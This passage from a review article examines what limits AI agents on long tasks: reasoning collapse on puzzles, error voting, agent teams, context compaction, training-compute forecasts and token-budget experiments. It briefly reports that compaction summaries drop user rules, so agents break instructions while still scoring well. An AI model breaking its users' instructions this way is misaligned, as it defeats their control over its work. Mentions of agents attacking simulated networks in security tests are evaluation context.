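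Lawsen also argued that long solutions don't fit within the token limit. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 or 13 disks. The objection holds for the largest puzzles, which Apple also removed, but an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggested that models choose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early could explain some of the shortened reasoning, but it doesn't explain the wrong moves. On eight-disk puzzles, the first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50. If the model had only stopped early, the moves it did list would have been correct.

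The most important objection for agents is that a model can write code instead of listing every move. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, using under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise rate. Writing out all 32,767 moves would take about 330,000 tokens.

Shojaee and colleagues replied that tools would hide what they wanted to measure, because a model could reproduce a well-known program for these puzzles without working through the problem. That is a fair reason to exclude tools from a study of unaided reasoning. But when an agent can run code, the cost of solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly depends on the number of disks. The puzzle results are therefore weak evidence about the cost of long tasks in which a short program can do the repetitive part.

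### Carrying out a given plan

Shojaee and colleagues also put the full solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. Performance still collapsed at about the same problem size. This suggests that a model can have the right algorithm and still fail to carry it out.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task designed to isolate execution from knowledge and planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of a set of five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model receives one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. The dictionary provides all the knowledge the model needs and the words provide the plan, so the model only has to carry it out.

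In the first experiment, models received one word per turn and had to answer without reasoning. The researchers compared Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) with Gemma3 models of 4 to 27 billion. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

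Larger models lasted for many more turns, and the benefit of size showed no sign of shrinking, although each family had only three or four sizes to compare. The extra size can't have helped by adding knowledge, because the prompt contains all the knowledge the task requires. A benchmark of single steps would not have shown most of this improvement, as the formula for compounding errors implies.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were on turn 100, so the length of the record was not the only cause. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect after 100 turns with a clean record, but they too got worse when it contained mistakes. The researchers call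 this effect self-conditioning. Language models learn to continue text plausibly, so a record full of errors makes them likely to produce more.

The effect of earlier errors disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer. They were equally accurate on turn 100 whether the earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Their training may have favored correct answers over likely ones. The software also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped the models approach each turn afresh.

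Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers at once. GPT-5 with reasoning completed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the error rate per step is constant, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,800 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro one in 540. Both would then be right on more than 99.8% of steps, but GPT-5 completed 18 times as many.

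Other ways of using tokens worked less well. Having Gemma3 12B answer each turn several times and taking the majority answer helped only slightly, even though it used as many tokens as step-by-step reasoning would. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals gave mixed results, partly because the checks filled the context window and partly because they contained errors of their own. Showing the model only the most recent turns helped considerably, but that works only when the older turns don't matter.

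Keeping a running total is much simpler than real agent work, where agents have many possible actions and can often undo a mistake. There is some evidence that self-conditioning occurs there too. When Sinha and colleagues read failed runs on three agent benchmarks, they judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled it. These estimates are rough because it is often unclear which step in a run was wrong.

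Sinha and colleagues conclude that the models Apple tested failed at execution, not reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues count reliable execution as part of reasoning, so the disagreement is partly about what "reasoning" means. The distinction still matters for the argument from cost because several known methods reduce execution errors.

### Newer models, with and without code

Studies published in 2026 found that newer models still break down on long puzzles when they work without tools. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles, three of them Apple's. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but dropped sharply beyond a size that varied by puzzle, and longer reasoning didn't reliably help.

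A sudden drop in accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi isn't necessarily a sign of pattern matching, because a constant error rate per move also produces a steep drop. Utsho and colleagues treat sudden drops in general as a sign of pattern matching, arguing that a model that really followed an algorithm would get worse gradually. Their threshold doesn't settle the matter either, because they define it as the point where accuracy falls fastest, and every declining curve has such a point.

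*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) varies the length of the task while keeping the number of disks fixed. Models had to write out the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks randomly relabelled so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. Accuracy still collapsed as c increased, and the curve matched a formula in which small random errors accumulate. The fit doesn't rule out other causes, but it shows that accuracy can collapse without a sudden failure of reasoning.

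*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tests whether code still helps when a model can't have memorised the solution. Each problem hides a randomly generated logical formula made of many terms. At each step, the model receives the earlier terms and a set of examples, and must find the next term. It has to work out what every earlier term contributes to each example and cancel it, so the calculation grows with the number of known terms. The researchers always supplied the correct earlier terms, so mistakes couldn't carry over from one step to the next.

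Without tools, both small and frontier models became far less likely to find the next term as the number of known terms grew, and the small models' accuracy collapsed sooner. When models could write and run code, the collapse largely disappeared, even for small models. The formulas were new, but the method for solving them is simple enough to program. The result supports using code for long calculations, but it does not show what happens when each step needs judgement.

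### A million steps without an error

When code can't do the steps, another option is to give each step to a separate model call and check the result. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, ran on gpt-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model. Each call received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned one move and the new position, from which the next call started.

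Several calls voted on every move. An answer won as soon as it had k more votes than any other. With k = 3, for example, it could win by three votes to none or by four to one. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, the votes are independent, and all the wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. The correct move then wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

With a single vote per move, a model that is right 99% of the time would make about 10,500 mistakes in the 20-disk puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes reduces the expected number to 107, a lead of three to about one, and a lead of four to 0.01. Each one-vote increase in the required lead adds roughly one vote per move but divides the expected number of mistakes by 99.

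For a fixed chance of overall success, the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the total cost is proportional to s × ln(s). At 99% accuracy per step, a task a thousand times longer needs a lead only one or two votes larger. In the half-life model, by contrast, the cost per success rises exponentially with task length.

The saving depends on voting after every step. If each call makes m moves before the vote, all m have to be right, which multiplies the cost by about 1/p^(m−1), where p is the accuracy per move. At 99% accuracy, voting after every 100 moves would cost 2.7 times as much as voting after every move, and voting after every 1,000 would cost about 23,000 times as much.

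In the actual run, a lead of three votes was enough to finish without an error. Voting settled most moves quickly, though one took 18 rounds. The system discarded badly formatted answers, and it discarded any longer than 750 tokens because answers over about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. The researchers estimated that the small model was thousands of dollars cheaper for this task than reasoning models, whose higher prices outweighed any gain in accuracy.

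The Tower of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. A known strategy determines every move, and the next call needs only a short description of the disks. Each step has one correct answer, so a program can count identical votes. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and tested only its execution. They also report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where the models split up the task themselves.

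Many long tasks, such as debugging a large program, lack these features. The next step may depend on much of what has happened so far, and there may be several good fixes that a program wouldn't recognise as equivalent. Voting also fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. This was rare for gpt-4.1-mini, which got no move wrong both times in two runs over the same 10,000 moves. But on METR's tasks, repeated runs usually all succeed or all fail, so extra votes would often repeat the same mistake.

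Isolating the steps also prevents recovery from errors. A call that receives only the current position can't detect an earlier error, so a wrong move that wins the vote becomes part of the next call's starting point. *LEAD* (2026), a follow-up that uses the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, treats this inability to recover as the main bottleneck.

### When teams of agents help

MAKER's calls exchange no messages, but in many systems several agents divide up a task and discuss it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work separately and the system joins their results. In a centralised team, a coordinator assigns work and checks it. In a decentralised team, agents debate with one another. A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its members can also message each other directly.

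The study tested nine models on six benchmarks. The strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Single agents and teams had the same tools, instructions and overall computing budget, so each agent in a team had less computing power to use than a single agent. The table shows average success rates.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 63% | 55% |
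| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 57% | 35% | 17% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | 35% | 28% |

The two extremes show that dividing a task among agents is useful when its parts can be done separately. In the financial tasks, one agent could study company filings while another read the news and a third looked at operations, and a coordinator combined their findings. In PlanCraft, each action depends on the one before. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the material and crafting it. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which everyone could already see, and used much of its budget on messages.

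Kim and colleagues also report that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The evidence for this threshold is mixed. The threshold matched the results for 94% of the combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. But the best teams did slightly better than single agents on WorkBench, where single agents already scored well above 45%, and centralised teams did worse than single agents on Terminal-Bench, where single agents scored below 45%. The statistical relationship behind the threshold was also no longer significant when the researchers accounted for similarity among results from the same benchmark. The tests on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench used only 20 tasks each, so small differences in their results mean little.

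Teams were less efficient even when they didn't reduce performance. A single agent took about 7 rounds per task, a centralised team 28 and a hybrid team 44. Single agents achieved about three times as many successes per token as centralised teams and five times as many as hybrid teams. Because the budget was fixed, the study can't show how much a team would gain from a larger budget, and that gain is often the reason to use a team.

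*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports how token use changes with team size when agents build web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but total token use kept rising as the team grew.

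## Context windows and model size as rival limits

Besides cost and accuracy, agents could be held back by tasks that involve more text than the context window can hold, models that do too little computation per token to solve a task, or a shortage of computing power for training better models. If cost is the limit, a user who spends more gets further. If the context window is the limit, agents fail on tasks that require considering too much material at once, even ones a person finishes quickly, and a larger token budget doesn't help. If computing power for training is the limit, new models improve more slowly even when users give them generous budgets.

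### Why long contexts are expensive

Nearly all current language models process text with attention, which compares each token with every earlier token and gives the most weight to the ones that seem relevant. One round of attention over N tokens therefore takes about N²/2 comparisons, and a model does many rounds. Each round takes 50 million comparisons at 10,000 tokens and 500 billion at a million tokens, so a text 100 times longer needs 10,000 times as many comparisons.

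Caching saves the model from processing old text again, but each new token still has to be compared with everything in the record. That takes 16 times as many comparisons after 256,000 tokens as after 16,000. The stored results also fill the chip's memory, so the chip can serve fewer users at once. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) measured the combined effect on rented chips. Serving a model with a window of 256,000 tokens instead of 16,000 multiplied the cost of each generated token by 3.6 for GLM 5.2, 5.6 for Kimi K2.6 and 7 for Qwen 3 Coder Next. The increase is smaller than 16-fold because much of the work per token doesn't depend on the length of the record. Users rarely notice this increase because developers usually quote one price per token whatever the length.

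Context windows have grown. GPT 5.6 Sol has a window of 1.05 million tokens, enough for *War and Peace* with almost 300,000 tokens to spare. Few tasks would exceed such a window if models could use all of it well.

### Accuracy falls before the window is full

*LOCA-bench* (2026) tests agents in environments of adjustable size. When the description of the environment was 8,000 tokens long, most models solved more than 70% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 96%. Average accuracy dropped quickly as the description grew. A gap between frontier and open-weight models appeared at around 32,000 tokens and widened until the frontier models were two to three times as accurate.

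Models show the same decline when they only answer questions about documents. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), all 26 models tested at both lengths were less accurate with 128,000 tokens of text than with 32,000. Many also invented answers more often when asked about things the documents never mention. GLM 4.5 Air's rate rose from 3% to 12%.

Researchers call this decline context rot. *Slipstream* (2026) cites losses of 14% to 85%, even when the text contains everything the model needs. *General Decision Models* (2026) located the sentence that answered each question and found that three models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, used evidence least well when it was near the middle of the text.

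A model's "effective" context window, the length up to which it works reliably, depends on the task. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) made the questions in its synthetic tasks harder while keeping the text at 128,000 tokens. Several frontier models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did well on easy questions, but every model's accuracy collapsed on hard ones. A model may easily find one fact in a long text but fail to combine many facts from it.

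### Working past the window

An agent rarely needs all its material at once. Belcak and colleagues point out that a scaffold can put a long input in a file and give the model a tool for reading parts of it. The scaffold can also compact the agent's record of its work.

Belcak and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol on software, web research and long documents. They report that frequent compaction, which typically kept contexts between 16,000 and 50,000 tokens, reduced accuracy little or not at all. Performance on software engineering tasks didn't collapse even when the scaffold compacted the context after every action.

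Compaction also works on projects that take hours. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on reproducing research papers, rebuilding programs from their documentation and training small language models. The scaffold summarised the record when it reached a set length, which was varied from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The GPT models averaged 15 to 28 summaries per run at the lowest setting and no more than about two at the highest. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same at every setting. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with frequent summaries, scoring 0.38 on paper reproduction at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 and above. The study used only three papers, two programs and two runs per setting, so it could have missed modest losses.

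Much of this success comes from files, because an agent that forgets what it wrote can open the file and read it again. Saving the whole record to disk before each summary brought no further gain, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on paper reproduction fell to about 0.24. Discarding the model's earlier reasoning before writing the summary lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43 but didn't lower the other two models' scores.

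### What summaries lose

Information that exists only in the record is more likely to be lost. In the program-rebuilding tasks, the prompt contained three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted about one of them, and the tenth omitted about two. Salle and colleagues also examined real sessions between users and coding agents. Summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can therefore score well after many summaries while breaking rules that are no longer in its context.

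*CompAct-Bench* (2026) isolates the damage from compaction by taking successful runs, replacing the record with a summary partway through and letting the agent continue. When compaction came later in the run, agents did worse on search tasks but better on coding tasks. A likely reason is that a coding agent's progress is saved in its files, while a search agent's findings may exist only in the text that the summary replaced. Agents that had lost information often repeated earlier work until their budgets ran out. A context problem can therefore look like a cost problem, because agents use more tokens for each success.

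Summaries can also introduce errors. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveyed the compaction prompts of 29 agent systems and found that most ask the model to record decisions and next steps. Once a guess or a plan is in the summary, the agent can't distinguish it from a fact established by a tool. Most of the failed runs in the study followed a specific entry in a summary. The proposed remedy is a second check that deletes entries with no source in the tools' output. According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), compaction removes 90% to 99% of the tokens, and the length and content of the summaries vary more from run to run as the record grows.

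Developers can train models to summarise better. *CompactionRL* (2026) makes compaction part of training, so the model is trained to write summaries and continue from them. But some work may depend on knowledge that is hard to write down, which even a good summary could miss. Continual learning would be one way to keep such knowledge, because it changes a model's parameters as the model works, whereas compaction changes only the text the model is given.

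The results so far suggest that agents don't need continual learning for self-contained projects whose progress is stored in files, but they may need it for jobs that last for months. In METR's small comparison, outside contractors were much slower than the code's maintainers, and an agent that starts from a summary is more like a contractor. Detailed notes could close part of that gap, since much of what a maintainer knows is facts about the code. The benchmarks can't measure how much of the gap notes would close, because they have fixed goals and no users who add or change instructions along the way.

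### A bounded amount of computation

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) makes a different argument, about the model itself. It starts from the fact that the computation a model does on a prompt depends on the prompt's length, not its difficulty. For N tokens, attention takes on the order of N² × d operations, where d is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. Sikka and Sikka ran a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on 17-token prompts and counted 109,243,372,873 operations every time, whether the prompt asked for an explanation of renewable energy or posed an algebra puzzle.

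From this they conclude that a model can't reliably carry out a task that needs more than N² × d steps. One example is listing every possible string of k tokens, because the number of strings grows exponentially with k. Another is multiplying two n × n matrices by the standard method, which takes n³ multiplications. They argue that the same limit can prevent one agent from checking another's answer. To verify by brute force that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, for example, an agent would have to compare it with about 6 × 10^16 alternatives.

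The argument is sound for a single token, but the model does a new round of computation for every token it writes. A computer processor also does a small, fixed amount of work in each cycle, yet it can complete very large calculations by storing intermediate results and using them in later cycles. Reasoning tokens let a model do the same, which helps explain why the models Sinha and colleagues tested could add far more numbers in a single turn when they reasoned first.

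Sikka and Sikka anticipate this reply. They answer that each step a reasoning model takes is still bounded, and that the token budget for reasoning is far too small for many complex tasks. The first point is weak when a long calculation consists of easy steps. The second is often true, but a token budget limits spending, so this is a form of the argument from cost.

The matrix example fails even by the paper's own count of available operations, which is N² for a prompt of N tokens. Two n × n matrices contain 2n² numbers, so a prompt that includes them has at least 2n² tokens. The model therefore has at least 4n⁴ operations available, more than the n³ multiplications required. It may still get the answer wrong, but not because it has too few operations.

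Agents can also run code, which lets the computer's processor do calculations instead of the model. For example, a few lines of Python will multiply two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, which takes a billion multiplications. In experiments by Koplow and colleagues, access to code prevented most of the collapse on long logical problems. Sikka and Sikka acknowledge that composite systems may overcome some of the limits of a single model.

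Tasks that really need exponentially many steps remain out of reach, but people and ordinary software can't do them either. Often there is a faster method. For example, dynamic programming, a standard technique, finds the shortest route through 20 cities in roughly 400 million steps, which a laptop can manage. Many useful checks, such as running a program's tests, are easier still. So for most agent work, the limit on computation per token affects how many tokens a task takes and whether the agent needs a tool, but seldom makes the task impossible.

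### If training compute grows more slowly

The argument that agents need ever more training compute is about future models, so it could produce a frontier plateau. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from two trends: METR's time horizon and the computing used for research and training had both grown exponentially for years. In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C and on A, a measure of how efficiently algorithms use it:

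Y = F(A × C)

Better algorithms come from experiments, which need computing of their own, E. New ideas also get harder to find. After a while, A therefore grows at λ/β times the rate of E, where λ measures how much extra experimental computing speeds up discovery and β how quickly discovery gets harder. If F is a power law with exponent γ, and C and E grow at the same rate, then

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

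Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. By these figures, multiplying training compute by ten while algorithms stay the same makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. Multiplying both kinds of compute by ten makes it 7.7 times as long, because algorithms improve too. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Researchers tested the power law on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with models of different sizes trained by the same methods. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with training compute in a roughly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, although it levelled off somewhat at the top. The researchers then adjusted for differences in how efficiently the models had used their training compute, since Llama models of every size had learned from the same text, and a straight line fitted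 better. They don't consider the test decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections, in which compute keeps growing at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows. Agents reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the growth they require falls in the slow period.

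The model is consistent with rapid progress today because the projected slowdown hasn't begun. Its main assumption is that computing, rather than research labour, limits the discovery of better algorithms. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth still cut horizon growth by about 45%. That calculation assumes OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year, but research labour could grow far faster if AI agents do much of the research. The model also explicitly excludes the case in which software progress sustains itself.

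### Ord on reinforcement learning

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems, and the training process strengthens whatever led to good results. In 2025, Ord argued that the second stage scales poorly. Using OpenAI's published charts for its early reasoning models, he estimated that matching the gain from 100 times more test-time compute requires about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

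One reason is that feedback is scarce. In pretraining the model learns from every token, whereas an attempt of many thousands of tokens may show only whether the final answer was right. This problem gets worse for agents as tasks get longer, because each attempt takes more compute and may still produce only one result.

Reinforcement learning nevertheless brought rapid progress because it started from such a small base. If it accounts for 1% of training compute, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%. Once it accounts for half, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, applies this idea to METR's time-horizon trend. If the trend sped up because reinforcement learning was catching up with pretraining, the boost would happen only once and move the long-term trend forward by less than a year. Ord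 expected developers to rely more on test-time compute instead, which would make each use of a model more expensive.

### Algorithms and pretraining in 2026

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), attributes most of the recent growth in capability to algorithmic progress rather than computing power. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed this figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there pointed out that the very strongest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

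Kaplan's account conflicts with the model of Whitfill and colleagues less than it seems to. A small final training run can follow many experiments, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. In the model, algorithms account for about half of the growth in time horizons (0.95/1.95), but Kaplan thinks they have contributed more than that to capabilities. Neither shows what would happen to algorithmic progress if the compute used for experiments stopped growing.

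Other evidence on this point is indirect. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. However, their largest runs used only 10^19 operations, and Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that a technique can bring almost no gain in a small run but a large gain in a big one. If many techniques are like this, slower growth in training compute would also reduce the benefit of new algorithms.

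Progress in pretraining has sped up, at least at OpenAI. In November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which reports how well the company's models since GPT-3.5 predict a fixed sample of its own code. The measure is log-perplexity, a form of pretraining loss. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, it is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token, so lower is better.

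METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The probability the model typically gave the correct token grew by about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it. The ratio depends on the fit, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times.

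Some of the acceleration may be OpenAI catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once, in which case the fast decline might not last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Ord suspects a measurement artifact, and that OpenAI acknowledges the sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the later acceleration look larger.

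In Mowshowitz's reading, OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Agents still became far more capable during that time, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149.

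This is compatible with Ord's view that reinforcement learning had an inexpensive early phase. But a slowdown in reinforcement learning need not halt progress if pretraining is improving again. So far the faster fall in loss hasn't produced a matching jump in results. According to Techkoll, neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's shows a break in trend in early 2026. Researchers at METR suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so capability can rise without a change in loss, and the two needn't speed up together.

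The table compares the evidence that each limit would produce with the evidence so far.

| Limit | Mechanism | Expected evidence if it were binding | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Models use long texts less accurately and at greater cost | Agents fail when a task needs too much text at once, whatever the budget | Accuracy drops early, but summaries and files keep strong agents working; rules and search findings can get lost |
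| Computation per token | A model does a bounded amount of work for each token | Neither more tokens nor tools help beyond a certain complexity | Reasoning and code extend what models can do, at a cost in tokens |
| Training compute | Time horizons grow in proportion to computing | Time horizons grow more slowly after compute growth slows | The projected slowdown starts around 2028; algorithms are improving quickly |
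| Reinforcement learning | Each further gain takes far more training | New models gain little unless pretraining or algorithms improve | Early gains were large, and OpenAI's pretraining loss is falling faster |

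## Experiments that raise the token budget

To test whether a single model plateaus, researchers run it on the same tasks with increasingly large token budgets and plot its success rate against the tokens it used. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the model would probably solve more tasks with a larger one. If the curve has flattened, the model may have reached its limit, or something in the test may have kept it from using the extra tokens.

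One long run provides results for many token budgets. Suppose an agent with a budget of 10 million tokens first submits a correct answer after using 3 million. The run counts as a failure at budgets below 3 million and as a success at larger ones. Averaging many such runs gives a success rate for each budget up to 10 million tokens, provided that the agents would have worked the same way with smaller budgets. This success rate can never fall as the budget grows, because a run still counts as a success even if the agent later replaces its correct answer with a wrong one.

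### The AI Security Institute's experiment

McFadyen and colleagues used this design at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. Their main experiment tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. The agents worked on five benchmarks. TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro test software work, and FrontierMath tests advanced mathematics. Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions from many subjects, and HealthBench scores answers to medical questions against criteria written by doctors.

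The researchers added AISI's earlier results on two security benchmarks, bringing the total to 12 models. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have results on all seven benchmarks. One of the security benchmarks is a set of 71 narrow tasks in which the agent exploits a weakness to find a hidden string of text. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Token caps ranged from 5 million per run on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on The Last Ones.

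In the main experiment, each agent attempted each task five times under each of two conditions and could submit up to 999 answers per run. Under one condition, the software confirmed only that it had saved the answer. Under the other, it reported whether the answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct one. The software also stopped a run when the agent kept submitting answers that a separate language model judged to be the same.

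The table compares success, averaged over models, at the budgets published tests usually allow and at the study's caps. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets, which puts the gains on a common scale.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
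| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's gain of 1.3 points may not indicate a plateau, because the cap was only 37% above the usual budget. If each doubling of the budget added the same number of points, a tenfold increase would add about nine. HealthBench scores did plateau under these conditions, since 625 times as many tokens added almost nothing. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because the study used only 12 of its problems, so the 11.7-point gain amounts to between one and two extra problems solved.

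To decide whether a curve had flattened, McFadyen and colleagues looked at the last doubling of the budget:

g = (success at the cap − success at half the cap) / log10(2)

The result, g, is the number of percentage points a tenfold increase would add at that rate. A curve below the one-point threshold gained less than 0.3 points from the last doubling. By this test, all six models were still improving at the cap on TerminalBench, as were all ten models on the narrow security tasks and three of five on The Last Ones. On HealthBench, all six had flattened within the usual budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models flattened early, while newer ones generally kept improving.

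On SWE-Bench Pro, some results were above the threshold and others below it, with no clear pattern. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 were still above it under both conditions, while Claude Opus 4.5 was above it only without feedback and Opus 4.6 only with feedback. These differences could easily be due to chance, because each curve summarises 500 runs and a single success can change the result. One success in the second half of the budget gives a g of 0.7, which counts as a plateau, and two give 1.3, which counts as continued growth.

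AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a blog post about this research, reports a much larger gain for software, with performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro rising by about 25% when the budget went from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The paper measures gains from the top of the range of limits used in published tests, while the post starts near the bottom. The limits for TerminalBench are on time, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours depending on the task, which McFadyen and colleagues converted to between 0.9 million and 7.3 million tokens. The limits for SWE-Bench Pro are on the number of rounds, and came to between 0.5 million and 16 million tokens. For TerminalBench, the post's lower baseline is closer to normal practice, because the median task has a limit of only 15 minutes.

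### Limits of the model and limits of the test

How runs ended helps show what caused a plateau. On SWE-Bench Pro, when agents received feedback, 69% of runs ended with a correct answer, 31% with repeated answers and only 0.3% because the tokens ran out. The software stopped a run for repetition only after an agent had submitted at least three equivalent answers in a row without running any commands in between, so most of the agents it stopped had probably run out of new solutions to try. A larger budget could hardly have changed these results, since almost no agent used up the budget it had. On TerminalBench, 13% of runs used the whole budget, more than a third of the unsuccessful runs. Some of those agents might have succeeded with more tokens.

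An agent that has stopped making progress in one long run may still find the answer if it starts again. McFadyen and colleagues found that ten runs of 3 million tokens solved 70% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks at least once, compared with 67% for one run of 30 million. They used a single, simple scaffold, so better tools or instructions might also raise the level at which the solve rate flattens.

Models with equally flat curves can have made very different amounts of progress. On The Last Ones, the curves for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much newer Mythos Preview both flattened before the cap. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have lacked the ability to go further, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

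Plateaus were more common in older models. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that the performance of many earlier models had flattened quickly because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from failures. Recent models could use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than those in typical security tests. Some evidence suggests that every generation plateaus eventually. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that scores on a range of benchmarks stop improving beyond some number of tokens. However, the largest useful budget has grown over time, so a flat curve is evidence only about the generation of models tested.

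### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can score higher at the same budget for three reasons, which McFadyen and colleagues measured separately:

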